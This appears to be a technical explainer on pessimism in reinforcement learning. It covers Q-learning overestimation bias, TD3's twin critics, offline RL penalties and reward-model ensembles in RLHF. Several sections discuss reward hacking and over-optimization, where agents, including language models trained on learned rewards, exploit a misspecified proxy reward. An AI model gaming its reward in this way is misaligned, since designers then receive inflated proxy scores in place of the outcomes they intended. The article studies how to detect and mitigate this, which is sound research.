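# Value estimation error versus objective misspecification in pessimistic reinforcement learning

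## Two sources of error in a learned value

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that its designers assign to what it does. The agent can go wrong by misjudging how much reward its actions will bring. It can also judge this correctly and still do something unwelcome, because the reward its designers specified differs from what they wanted. Researchers have a well-tested remedy for a common form of misjudgment, which is to make the agent pessimistic. A pessimistic agent acts on a deliberately low estimate of future reward, lowered most where the estimate is uncertain. Some researchers now also use pessimism against badly chosen rewards.

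### A pit with the wrong reward

A classroom exercise shows how similar the two errors can look. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a browser tool in which students watch an agent learn to cross a five-by-five grid. The agent's state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are the four moves. It starts in one corner and receives +10 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner, −10 for entering either of two pits, and −0.1 for each ordinary step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or a pit.

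A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. To compare policies, the tool discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t further steps by 0.95ᵗ. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from that state onward. The shortest walk to the goal takes eight steps and yields a total discounted reward of 6.38 from the start.

Students then edit the pit reward. Jueng tried +5 and +20, and the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten training runs at each setting. He also computed the best policy for each version with value iteration, which finds exact values when the rules of the environment are fully known.

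| Pit reward | Value of walking to the goal | Value of walking to a pit | Best policy | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (default) | 6.38 | −8.86 | goal | goal |
| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | goal | pit |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | pit | pit |

A pit is four steps away, so a pit reward R is worth 0.95³ × R − 0.285 from the start, where 0.285 is the discounted cost of the three steps before it. This exceeds the goal's value of 6.38 when R is above 7.774. Below that threshold, an agent that enters the pit has failed to maximize the reward as written. At +5, the pit was closer than the goal and ended the episode, so the agent never explored far enough to learn that the goal was worth more. At +20, the agent learned the best policy for the reward it was given, but the reward was misspecified.

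Comparing the learned policy with the optimal policy for the reward as written separates the two cases. If they differ, the agent has not learned to maximize the reward. If they agree and the behavior is still bad, the reward is misspecified. Jueng reports first mistaking the +5 case for reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a flawed reward. The test is easy in a 25-cell environment, but nobody can compute the optimal policy for a robot or a language model, so researchers have to infer the cause from indirect evidence.

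### Splitting the error

Q-learning, the method in Jueng's tool, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every action a in every state s. After each step it moves one estimate toward a target:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Larger systems replace the table of estimates with a neural network. A learned function that predicts the total future reward of an action is called a critic. Its training target includes its own prediction for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping carries the effect of a distant reward back to earlier states, one state at a time, and it spreads errors in the same way.

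Taking the maximum over actions in the target biases value estimates upward. If several actions are equally good and the critic's estimates scatter around the right value, the largest estimate is probably too high, and bootstrapping carries the excess back to earlier states. The best-known remedy for this overestimation bias is to train two critics and build the targets from the lower of their two predictions. A learned value can also be too low. Jueng's agent at +5 valued the pit about right but the route to the goal too low, so a pessimistic critic would not have helped.

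For any action, let L be the learned value. Let S be the correct value under the specified reward, which is the reward the agent trains on, also known as the proxy. Let T be the correct value under the true reward, written r*, which expresses what the designers want. S and T refer to the same policy. Then

L − T = (L − S) + (S − T)

L − S is the estimation error, and S − T is the misspecification error. This split depends on each reward function having its own value functions in the same environment, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states in its definitions. S − T is the expected discounted sum of the specified reward minus the true reward along the policy's trajectory, and this sum does not include the critic's estimates.

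This example treats the tool's default rewards as the true ones. With the pit at +20, walking to a pit has a correct value of 16.86 under the specified reward and −8.86 under the true reward, a misspecification error of 25.72. An agent with a perfect critic would still have all of this error in its value estimate. A wrong reward misleads a perfect optimizer only when it changes which policy is best. With the pit at +5, the misspecification error on that walk is still 12.86, but it does no harm by itself because the goal remains the better destination under both rewards.

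More experience, more critics and longer training can all reduce estimation error, but none of them corrects the specified reward. Longer training can even make matters worse, because a more capable optimizer is better at finding places where the specified reward exceeds the true one. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small generated environments (gridworlds, trees and random transition tables). They paired a true reward with a series of increasingly distant proxies and solved each problem by value iteration, which left almost no estimation error. In 19.3% of the experiments, stronger optimization of the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, which shows that the decline can occur without misestimated values. Because they drew the rewards at random, the percentage is a poor guide to how often human designers misspecify rewards.

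*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) defines a policy change as inducing reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the observed reward but lowers the expected return under the intended one.

### When the reward is itself learned

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people instead of writing it by hand. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is a logistic function of the difference between the two responses' scores.

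The reward model then serves as the specified reward. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n, drawing n responses and keeping the one that scores highest. Developers can also train the language model itself on the scores by reinforcement learning. They usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting policy, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Either method can lead to over-optimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Human judgments are expensive, so many experimenters use a larger reward model, called the gold reward, in place of the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses this setup.

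The KL penalty limits the damage but does not correct any score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) starts from the exact solution of the penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and then rescales, where r is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A response that the reward model overrates by one point gets an extra factor of e^(1/λ) before rescaling. That factor is about 7 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1.

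The two errors are harder to separate when the reward is learned. Best-of-n uses no critic, so the score of a response is its value (L = S), and any error in the reward model counts as misspecification error. Yet more data would remove some of that error, just as it would remove a critic's error.

A thought experiment separates the parts. Imagine training the reward model over and over, each time with a new sample of comparisons and a new random seed, and let r̄ be the average of all the resulting models. The error of any single model r₁ is then

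r₁ − r* = (r₁ − r̄) + (r̄ − r*)

The difference r₁ − r̄ is sampling error, which varies from one training run to the next. The difference r̄ − r* is systematic error, which remains after averaging over runs. These correspond to variance and bias in statistics. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) recounts the classical way to estimate them, which is to retrain under different seeds or data samples. Retraining a reward model is enough to estimate the variance, but measuring the bias also requires access to r*.

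Sampling error comes from having finitely many labels, some of them wrong by chance. If a quarter of all labels flip at random, a response that would have won 90% of its comparisons wins 70% of them. It still wins most of them, so with enough comparisons the reward model will rank it correctly. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) describes a pessimistic estimate designed for this kind of error. The estimate subtracts from each learned reward an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons make the deduction ten times smaller.

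Systematic error does not shrink as the sample grows, because it comes from what the labels, the pretraining or the model class leave out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works through a case in which the conditions raters share while labeling push their judgments the same way. Suppose this turns an even preference, 0.50, into 0.53. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learned scores then differ by about 0.12 when they should be equal. More labels from the same raters only make the estimate of 0.53 more precise. Standard measures of uncertainty also miss the problem because, as *RewardUQ* (2026) explains, they assume that one fixed reward function generated all the labels, with random noise added. They do not test whether that function matches what the designers want.

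Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if n reward models come independently from the same training process, a policy optimized against their mean approaches the policy optimized against r̄, and the gap in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The policy optimized against r̄ is the best available at that KL penalty if r̄ equals r*, but if r̄ is biased, the ensemble still converges on the policy for the biased reward.

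Whether an error counts as sampling error or systematic error depends on what varies in the imagined retraining. Reward models built on the same pretrained network share the errors caused by what that network fails to represent, and averaging the models does not remove them. If pretraining is also repeated, some of this shared error may become variation between models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that methods that optimize against the worst reward in a computed uncertainty set account for uncertainty from a finite sample of preferences, but not for uncertainty in the pretrained representations.

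Taking the minimum instead of the mean does not remove the error that all ensemble members share. Member i gives a response the score r* + b + eᵢ, where b is the shared error and eᵢ is the error specific to that member. The lowest score is r* + b + min eᵢ, which still includes all of b. A penalty for disagreement does not remove b either, because b cancels out of every difference between members. Pessimism can lower a response's ranking when the eᵢ are widely spread, but this offsets the shared error only if b tends to be large and positive where the members disagree.

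### From critics to reward models

The case for pessimistic reward models rests partly on results about critics. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) score each response by the lowest of several reward estimates. They cite four works in support of using the minimum, and two of these, on conservative Q-learning and randomized ensembled double Q-learning, are about value estimation. Coste and colleagues credit their penalty for disagreement among reward models to earlier work that includes two methods from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset.

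Work on RLHF has also adopted the vocabulary of offline reinforcement learning. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) attributes reward hacking to over-estimation in the proxy reward. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes the exploitation of an inaccurate reward model as a problem already well known in offline reinforcement learning. The analogy is fair for sampling error, since a reward model that overrates an unusual response after training on few comparisons is much like a critic that overrates a rarely tried action. Extending the analogy to systematic error requires a separate argument.

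Evidence that pessimism reduces L − S may also tell us something about S − T, because S − T depends on the policy and pessimism changes the policy. Pessimism tends to keep an agent near the states and actions that its training data represent well. If the specified reward is most wrong outside that region, a pessimistic agent will avoid some of the resulting harm without any information about r*.

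Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, explicitly makes the required assumption that the expected size of the gap between proxy and true reward is at most some increasing function of the disagreement among critics and the disagreement among human annotators. Her experiments show why this assumption matters. In a ten-by-ten grid, three trap cells gave a reward that the true objective did not endorse. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard Q-learning agent visited the traps about 4,290 times. Conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not cover, made about 4,367 visits. Although the trap reward was false, the data covered it thoroughly, so this method did little to lower the traps' estimated value.

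Singha's own method, which discounts reward where critics or annotators disagree, cut trap visits to 274. But one of her three simulated annotators was designed to give erratic scores at the traps, so the experiment built in the correlation that the method assumes. On a smaller grid, discounting on critic disagreement alone reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4. This result is harder to explain, because the critics had trained on the observed rewards and had no information about which of them were false.

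## Twin critics in simulated locomotion: the TD3 experiments

The best-known success of pessimism is in controlling simulated robots. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) trained agents to run, hop and walk with an algorithm called TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient). TD3 uses the lower of two critics' predictions to reduce overestimation bias. They took the reward of each task as given.

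### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias in a simple case. Suppose n actions are equally good and the estimate for each is off by a random amount drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. Each error is zero on average, but Q-learning builds its target from the highest estimate, and the highest of n such errors averages ε(n−1)/(n+1). This is a third of ε with two actions and two thirds with five. After discounting, the target is too high by γε(n−1)/(n+1) on average.

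The bias is smaller when one action is clearly best, because noise then rarely changes which estimate is highest. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a larger bias in navigation, where many moves lead to equally good places, than in games, where few moves are good. The bias does not require uniform noise. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (Hwang and Hong, 2025) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected maximum of several random quantities is at least the maximum of their expectations.

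Bootstrapping can make the bias much larger. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and five equally good actions in every state, a single update adds an excess of 0.066. But the estimates for the next state are already too high for the same reason, and the target includes 99% of that excess, so the total levels off at 6.6, a hundred times the contribution of one update. Thrun and Schwartz saw errors of this order in a simulated robot that earned +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no correct value could be above 1.

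Overestimation does damage when it is uneven, since an equal excess everywhere would not change which action looks best. Along a path to a distant goal, discounting makes each state worth only slightly less than the next, so a small overestimate of one state can make it look better than the one after it. For a 60-step path with five actions per state and a goal reward of 1, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning should be expected to fail once ε exceeds 0.00943.

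### Double Q-learning

Q-learning uses the same estimates to select an action and to value it, so an error that makes an action look best also enters the target. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates the two steps by keeping two tables of estimates, QA and QB, which learn from separate experiences. To update QA, the algorithm selects the action with the highest QA value in the next state but uses that action's QB value in the target. It updates QB the same way, with the roles swapped. QB also has errors, but they are unrelated to the errors that led to the action's selection.

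Van Hasselt compared Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. A player can place any of 170 bets or stop for a payoff of $0, and almost every $1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning with one learning-rate schedule estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule gave estimates of about $9.60. The payouts were random but had the right averages, so the excess was entirely estimation error. Double Q-learning converged much more quickly.

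Double Q-learning can also underestimate the maximum action value, because the action with the highest QA is sometimes not the best one, and its true value is then below that maximum.

### Why TD3 takes a minimum

Q-learning compares all the actions available in a state. A robot whose joints accept any torque within a range has infinitely many actions, so researchers usually train a second network, the actor, to output an action directly. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate of the action's value. These actor-critic methods don't explicitly take a maximum over actions, so it was unclear whether they shared Q-learning's overestimation bias.

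Fujimoto and colleagues proved that they do, under mild conditions. The proof compares two small changes to the same policy. One change follows the critic's estimates uphill, and the other follows the correct values uphill. If the critic does not, on average, underrate the policy that results from following the correct values, then

critic's estimate of the critic-guided policy ≥ critic's estimate of the value-guided policy ≥ correct value of the value-guided policy ≥ correct value of the critic-guided policy

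The outer inequalities hold because each policy update scores at least as well as the other under the value function it follows. The critic's estimate for the policy it guided is therefore too high or, at best, exactly right.

Fujimoto and colleagues measured this bias in two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker2d. They trained both with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an actor-critic method with one critic. At intervals, they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted reward that the current policy collected over 1,000 episodes, starting from states the agent had already visited. The critic's estimates were clearly too high. The episodes counted the same reward that the critic had trained on, so the gap between the two averages measures L − S, the estimation error, and contains no misspecification error.

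They next tried two versions of double Q-learning. One evaluated actions with a slowly updated copy of the critic, but the copy was so similar to the original that the overestimation hardly changed. The other trained two actors and two critics, and evaluated each actor's choice with the opposite critic. This reduced the bias without eliminating it. They attribute the remaining bias to the critics being "not entirely independent", since each one's predictions enter the other's targets and both learn from the same replay buffer, the store of past experience. An actor usually chooses an action that its own critic overrates, and in some states the opposite critic overrates that action even more.

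Clipped double Q-learning caps the opposite critic's estimate at that of the actor's own critic, so the target uses the lower of the two. To save computation, TD3 uses one actor instead of two and gives both critics the same target. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) lists these as departures from van Hasselt's algorithm, in which each estimate has its own target and selects its own action.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates can push values too low. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that this underestimation can hold learning at values below the optimum. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred underestimation to overestimation because an actor avoids actions with low estimates, so the error spreads less.

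### The target, term by term

After each step in the simulator, TD3 computes the target

y = r + γ × min(Q₁′(s′,a′), Q₂′(s′,a′))

- r is the reward for the step, exactly as the simulator returned it.
- γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in these experiments.
- s′ is the state after the step.
- a′ is the action that a slowly updated copy of the actor would take in s′, plus a little random noise. The noise makes the target depend on a small range of actions, so a narrow peak in the estimates has less influence.
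- Q₁′ and Q₂′ are slowly updated copies of the two critics. Each update moves them 0.5% of the way toward the current versions, which keeps the targets from shifting too fast.

If the step ends the episode in failure, the target y is just r. Each update moves both critics' estimates toward y, and every second update also moves the actor toward actions with higher Q₁ values.

TD3 computes the target for both critics by adding the reward to the discounted minimum of their predictions for the next state. If the specified reward for a step exceeds the true reward by m, both critics receive a target that is too high by m, and taking the lower prediction does not correct it. Bootstrapping carries this error back to earlier states in both critics, as part of the misspecification error S − T.

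Write Q for the correct value of an action under the specified reward (the same quantity as S), and e₁ and e₂ for the estimation errors of the two critics, so that Qᵢ = Q + eᵢ. Then

min(Q₁, Q₂) = Q + min(e₁, e₂) = T + (S − T) + min(e₁, e₂)

The minimum acts on the estimation errors only. How far it lowers the estimate depends on how much those errors differ. The lower of two numbers is their mean minus half the distance between them:

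min(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 − |e₁ − e₂|/2

Let the errors be normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The first term on the right is then zero on average. The difference e₁ − e₂ is normal with standard deviation σ√(2(1−ρ)), and the expected absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Halving the product gives

E[min(e₁, e₂)] = −σ√((1−ρ)/π)

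Taking the minimum of the two critics shifts the value estimate by −0.56σ on average when their errors are independent. The shift shrinks to −0.40σ at a correlation of 0.5 and −0.18σ at 0.9, and it is zero when the critics make exactly the same errors. *Hybrid TD3* (2026) derives the independent case, −σ/√π, and notes that critics trained on shared replay data may have correlated errors.

If the critics' errors have a positive correlation ρ, each error can be modelled as a shared part with variance ρσ² plus an independent part with variance (1−ρ)σ². As with reward models, taking the minimum does not remove the shared error, however many critics there are. Ten critics with independent errors would lower the estimate by about 1.54σ, but this figure too must be multiplied by √(1−ρ) when the errors are correlated. The dependence between critics that Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge therefore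 limits how well the minimum can correct even estimation error. This dependence is probably stronger in the final version of TD3, where both critics learn from identical targets, than in the two-actor version they were discussing.

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates may still offset some shared error on rarely tried actions, where a lack of data can cause both the error and disagreement between the critics. Fujimoto and colleagues also note that the expected minimum falls as the errors become more variable, so the policy shifts toward states whose values the critics estimate reliably. A false reward that the agent receives on every visit does not create a comparable source of disagreement.

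The paper's supplement proves convergence for small problems in which the agent can store every value in a table and tries every action again and again. Both estimates move toward the same target, so each update with learning rate α multiplies the gap between them by 1 − α. As the gap shrinks to zero, taking the minimum stops having any effect, and both estimates converge to the optimal values for the reward as written, even if that reward is wrong.

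### An illustration with three actions

In an invented example, an agent must choose between actions A, B and C, whose true values are 10, 6 and 5. The specified reward mistakenly adds 8 to B.

| Action | True value | Correct value under the specified reward | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| B | 6 | 14 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

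With critic 1 alone, the agent takes C. Critic 1 overestimates C's value by 11, all of it estimation error, and critic 2's estimate does not contain the same error. When the agent uses the minimum of the two estimates, C no longer has the highest value, so the agent takes B.

B is the right choice under the specified reward, but the designers wanted A. The critics' disagreement doesn't reveal this problem, because their estimates differ by 0.4 for both actions. Adding more critics would not lead the agent to A either, because they would train on the same reward and their estimates would scatter around 14 for B and 10 for A. If the scatter is equally wide for both actions, taking the minimum lowers both values by the same expected amount, so B keeps its lead of 4.

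The switch from C to B raises the specified value from 5 to 14 but the true value only from 5 to 6. An experimenter who measured success by the specified reward would see a large improvement and have no sign that a better action was available.

### Results on seven tasks

Fujimoto and colleagues tested TD3 on seven standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In four of them, a simulated body has to move forward: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target, and in the other two tasks, the agent has to balance a single pendulum and a double pendulum, respectively. Each agent trained for one million steps. Every 5,000 steps, they turned off the agent's exploration noise and averaged its total reward over ten episodes. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

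*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* compares TD3 with the original DDPG, its own retuned version of DDPG, and four other algorithms of the time. The scores are the highest average returns reached during training.

| Task | TD3 | Original DDPG | Retuned DDPG | Best of the four others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,637 | 3,306 | 8,577 | 2,347 |
| Hopper | 3,564 | 2,020 | 1,860 | 2,997 |
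| Walker2d | 4,683 | 1,844 | 3,098 | 3,318 |
| Ant | 4,372 | 1,005 | 889 | 1,822 |
| Reacher | −3.60 | −6.51 | −4.01 | −4.26 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,337 | 9,356 | 8,370 | 9,082 |

TD3 had or tied for the best score on every task except the double pendulum, where the original DDPG was ahead by 0.2%. One of the four other algorithms was an early version of Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). "Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" notes that a newer version of SAC had adopted the minimum of two critics and was competitive with TD3 on most tasks.

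These scores do not isolate the effect of taking the minimum of the two critics, because TD3 also delays the actor's updates and adds noise to the target action. The paper therefore tests TD3 with one component removed at a time. It also tests replacing the minimum with double Q-learning, using two actors and two critics. The scores in these experiments are averages over the last ten evaluations.

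| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target action | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

Removing the minimum lowered the score by 80% on Ant and by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d, but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah. Adding only the minimum to the paper's retuned DDPG raised the Ant score from 564 to 3,819 but cut the HalfCheetah score from 8,401 to 6,470. The minimum clearly helps on some tasks, and its benefit depends on how much overestimation was hurting performance.

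All these scores are sums of the reward that the agents trained on. The TD3 experiments used the original tasks "with no modifications to the environment or reward", which was sensible for comparing algorithms but meant that the scores could not reveal misspecification. If the Ant reward had favored an awkward lunge over a walk, an agent that learned to lunge well would have scored higher than one that walked. Detecting this would have required a separate measure of what the designers wanted.

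Such a problem did appear in later work on humanoid robots. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a faster version of TD3 to train a simulated Unitree G1 robot to walk. Earlier developers had tuned the reward for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in this field. PPO produced a natural walk with this reward, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unfit for a real robot. The researchers fixed this by adding stronger penalties to the reward. When they trained PPO on the new reward, the robot walked too slowly to be useful. They concluded that the total reward in an episode may not capture how useful a policy is in practice.

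This comparison changed the whole algorithm, so it does not isolate the effect of twin critics. But it shows that a reward can look adequate with one algorithm and prove misspecified with another. The remedy here was to change r.

### Is the minimum still necessary?

Researchers still treat overestimation as a serious problem, but they disagree on whether taking the minimum of two critics is the best remedy. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teaches it as the standard target for SAC. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it in an algorithm meant for many kinds of tasks, and Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, also subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In the MuJoCo experiments of *ADDQ* (2025), the minimum did far better than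 either a single critic or ordinary double Q-learning. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which the critic predicts a distribution of returns and training discards the highest values, and reports that performance dropped substantially without it.

Whether the minimum or the average of the two critics works better seems to depend partly on the networks. In the FastTD3 experiments, the minimum generally did better when the networks had no layer normalization, a technique that rescales the signals within each layer. Later that year, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used layer normalization and got better results from the average. The size of the actor matters too. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that replacing the minimum in SAC with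 the mean, or even the maximum, reduced underestimation and often improved agents with small actor networks.

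## Critic ensembles that learn from a fixed dataset

The agents in the TD3 experiments could correct a mistaken estimate by acting on it. If a critic overrated an action, the actor soon chose it, the simulator returned a lower reward than expected, and later updates lowered the estimate. An offline reinforcement learning agent gets no such correction because it learns only from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving.

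### Why errors grow when the agent cannot test its guesses

A critic that trains on a fixed dataset can fit the recorded actions well, but it has to extrapolate to all the others. Some of those estimates will be too high, and the actor shifts toward the overestimated actions. The training target then includes the critic's estimate for the actor's next action, even if that action never appears in the data. Bootstrapping spreads any overestimate to earlier states, and the dataset has no outcomes for the missing action that could correct it.

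Two critics are usually too few to stop this. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) trained standard SAC, which uses the lower of two critics' value estimates, on 18 datasets from HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert trained in the simulator scores 100. SAC averaged 16.2, while an agent that imitated the recorded actions averaged 49.9. SAC did well when the data were broad, scoring 86.8 on a HalfCheetah dataset that contained an expert's whole training history.

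Even one rarely tried action can mislead an agent. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose average rewards are 1 and 0, where each observed reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The dataset has N − 1 observations of the better action and only one of the worse action. An agent that picks the action with the higher observed average will choose the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however large N is, and its error rate approaches 16% as N grows. More data on the better action cannot fix this, because the error comes from the single observation of the worse one.

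The remedy is to subtract a penalty that depends on n, the number of times each action appears in the data. Chen and colleagues use √(2 log(4A/δ)/n), where A is the number of actions and δ is an acceptable probability of failure. With two actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 3.19 for an action with one observation and 0.10 for an action with 999. The worse action is now chosen only if its single observed reward is above about 4.1, which happens in about 2 of every 100,000 datasets.

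### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, assumes that an episode lasts H steps and that each reward is between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and works backward. At each step it computes

Q̂(s,a) = (estimated reward + estimated value of the next state) − Γ(s,a)

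It then limits the result to the range of rewards still available. In each state, it picks the action with the highest Q̂ and uses that Q̂ as the state's value when it moves one step back.

With probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty Γ(s,a) must be at least as large as the error in the estimate inside the parentheses for every state, action and step at once. When the agent can store every value in a table, a penalty proportional to 1/√n meets this condition. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a simple version of about H/√n and a tighter one that replaces H with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value.

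Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that the algorithm returns. Jin and colleagues prove that, whenever the penalty covers the errors,

value of π* − value of π̂ ≤ 2 × (expected sum of Γ along the path of π*)

The proof uses the shortfall of each Q̂, which is how far it falls below the value it would have if computed with the true rewards and transitions for that step. Because Γ covers the error, the shortfall is between 0 and 2Γ. The loss from using π̂ is at most the sum of the shortfalls along the path of π* minus the sum along the path of π̂. The second sum cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves the bound. Without a penalty, some shortfalls would be negative, meaning that Q̂ is too high, and π̂ would tend to follow a path with large overestimates because it picks actions by their estimated values. Jin and colleagues call this "spurious correlation".

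The bound depends only on how well the data cover the path of the best policy. Poor coverage of bad actions does no harm, because the penalty lowers their estimated value. If the data cover the best path well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by much in the worst case.

Both values in the bound use the reward function that generated the recorded rewards. Jin and colleagues state this explicitly in an assumption they call compliance, which requires the dataset's rewards and next states to come from the same environment in which they measure the loss. In most of their offline analysis, Chen and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function exactly, so their penalty covers only uncertainty about the next state. Even when the agent infers rewards from human choices,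 as in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), the larger penalty covers only the error in estimating the reward behind those choices. The guarantee therefore applies to S, the value under the specified reward, and extends to T only if the two rewards agree.

### How many critics does it take?

A robot controlled by a neural network almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so the visit count n is not useful. Researchers use disagreement among critics instead. All the critics are trained on the recorded actions, so their predictions for those actions are similar, but they extrapolate differently to other actions.

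An and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea by increasing the number of critics in SAC from two to N and still taking the minimum. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, as assumed earlier, the average reduction grows only from 0.56σ with two critics to 2.2σ with 50 and 3.0σ with 500, so a strong penalty requires many critics.

The table shows some of their results, with the number of critics in parentheses. Medium datasets come from a policy about a third as good as the expert. Conservative Q-learning was the strongest earlier method in their comparison.

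| Dataset | SAC (2) | Conservative Q-learning | SAC with more critics | With diversified critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Walker2d, medium | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 (100) | 115.1 (10) |
| Average of all 18 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

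Hopper needed 200 to 500 critics, depending on the dataset. An and colleagues traced this to critics that were too alike. Near a recorded action, the critics' estimates often sloped the same way, so an actor could move away from the data in some direction without causing much disagreement. Taking the minimum of the estimates then barely penalized the resulting action.

To fix this, they added a term that pushes the critics' slopes apart at recorded actions to the training objective. On the medium Hopper dataset, 50 critics scored 7.3 without this term and 101.6 with it. On data from a random policy, however, the term lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7 at the same setting.

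The diversified critics' estimates differed mainly for actions missing from the data. On the Walker2d expert dataset, the standard deviation of their estimates was 1.2 for actions like those in the data and 10.5 for random actions. This is the right pattern for preventing extrapolation errors, but it also means that the penalty is small for any action the dataset covers well, including one whose recorded reward is too high.

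### Independent and shared targets

In the method of An and colleagues, every critic learns from the same target, which contains the minimum of all their predictions. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue that sharing targets makes the critics' disagreement a poor measure of uncertainty. In their alternative, critic i computes its own target,

yᵢ = r + γ × Qᵢ(s′,a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. The critics never see one another's predictions. Only when the agent updates its policy does it combine them, by subtracting a multiple of their standard deviation from their mean.

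To compare the two approaches, Ghasemipour and colleagues analyzed very wide neural networks that differ only in their random initial weights. Let dᵢ be the part of critic i's predictions for the next states that comes from its initial weights and remains after fitting the data once. Bootstrapping spreads these differences from state to state, and a matrix W describes how. The penalties for a fixed policy are then

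- independent targets: the standard deviation of W × dᵢ across critics
- shared targets: W × the standard deviation of dᵢ across critics

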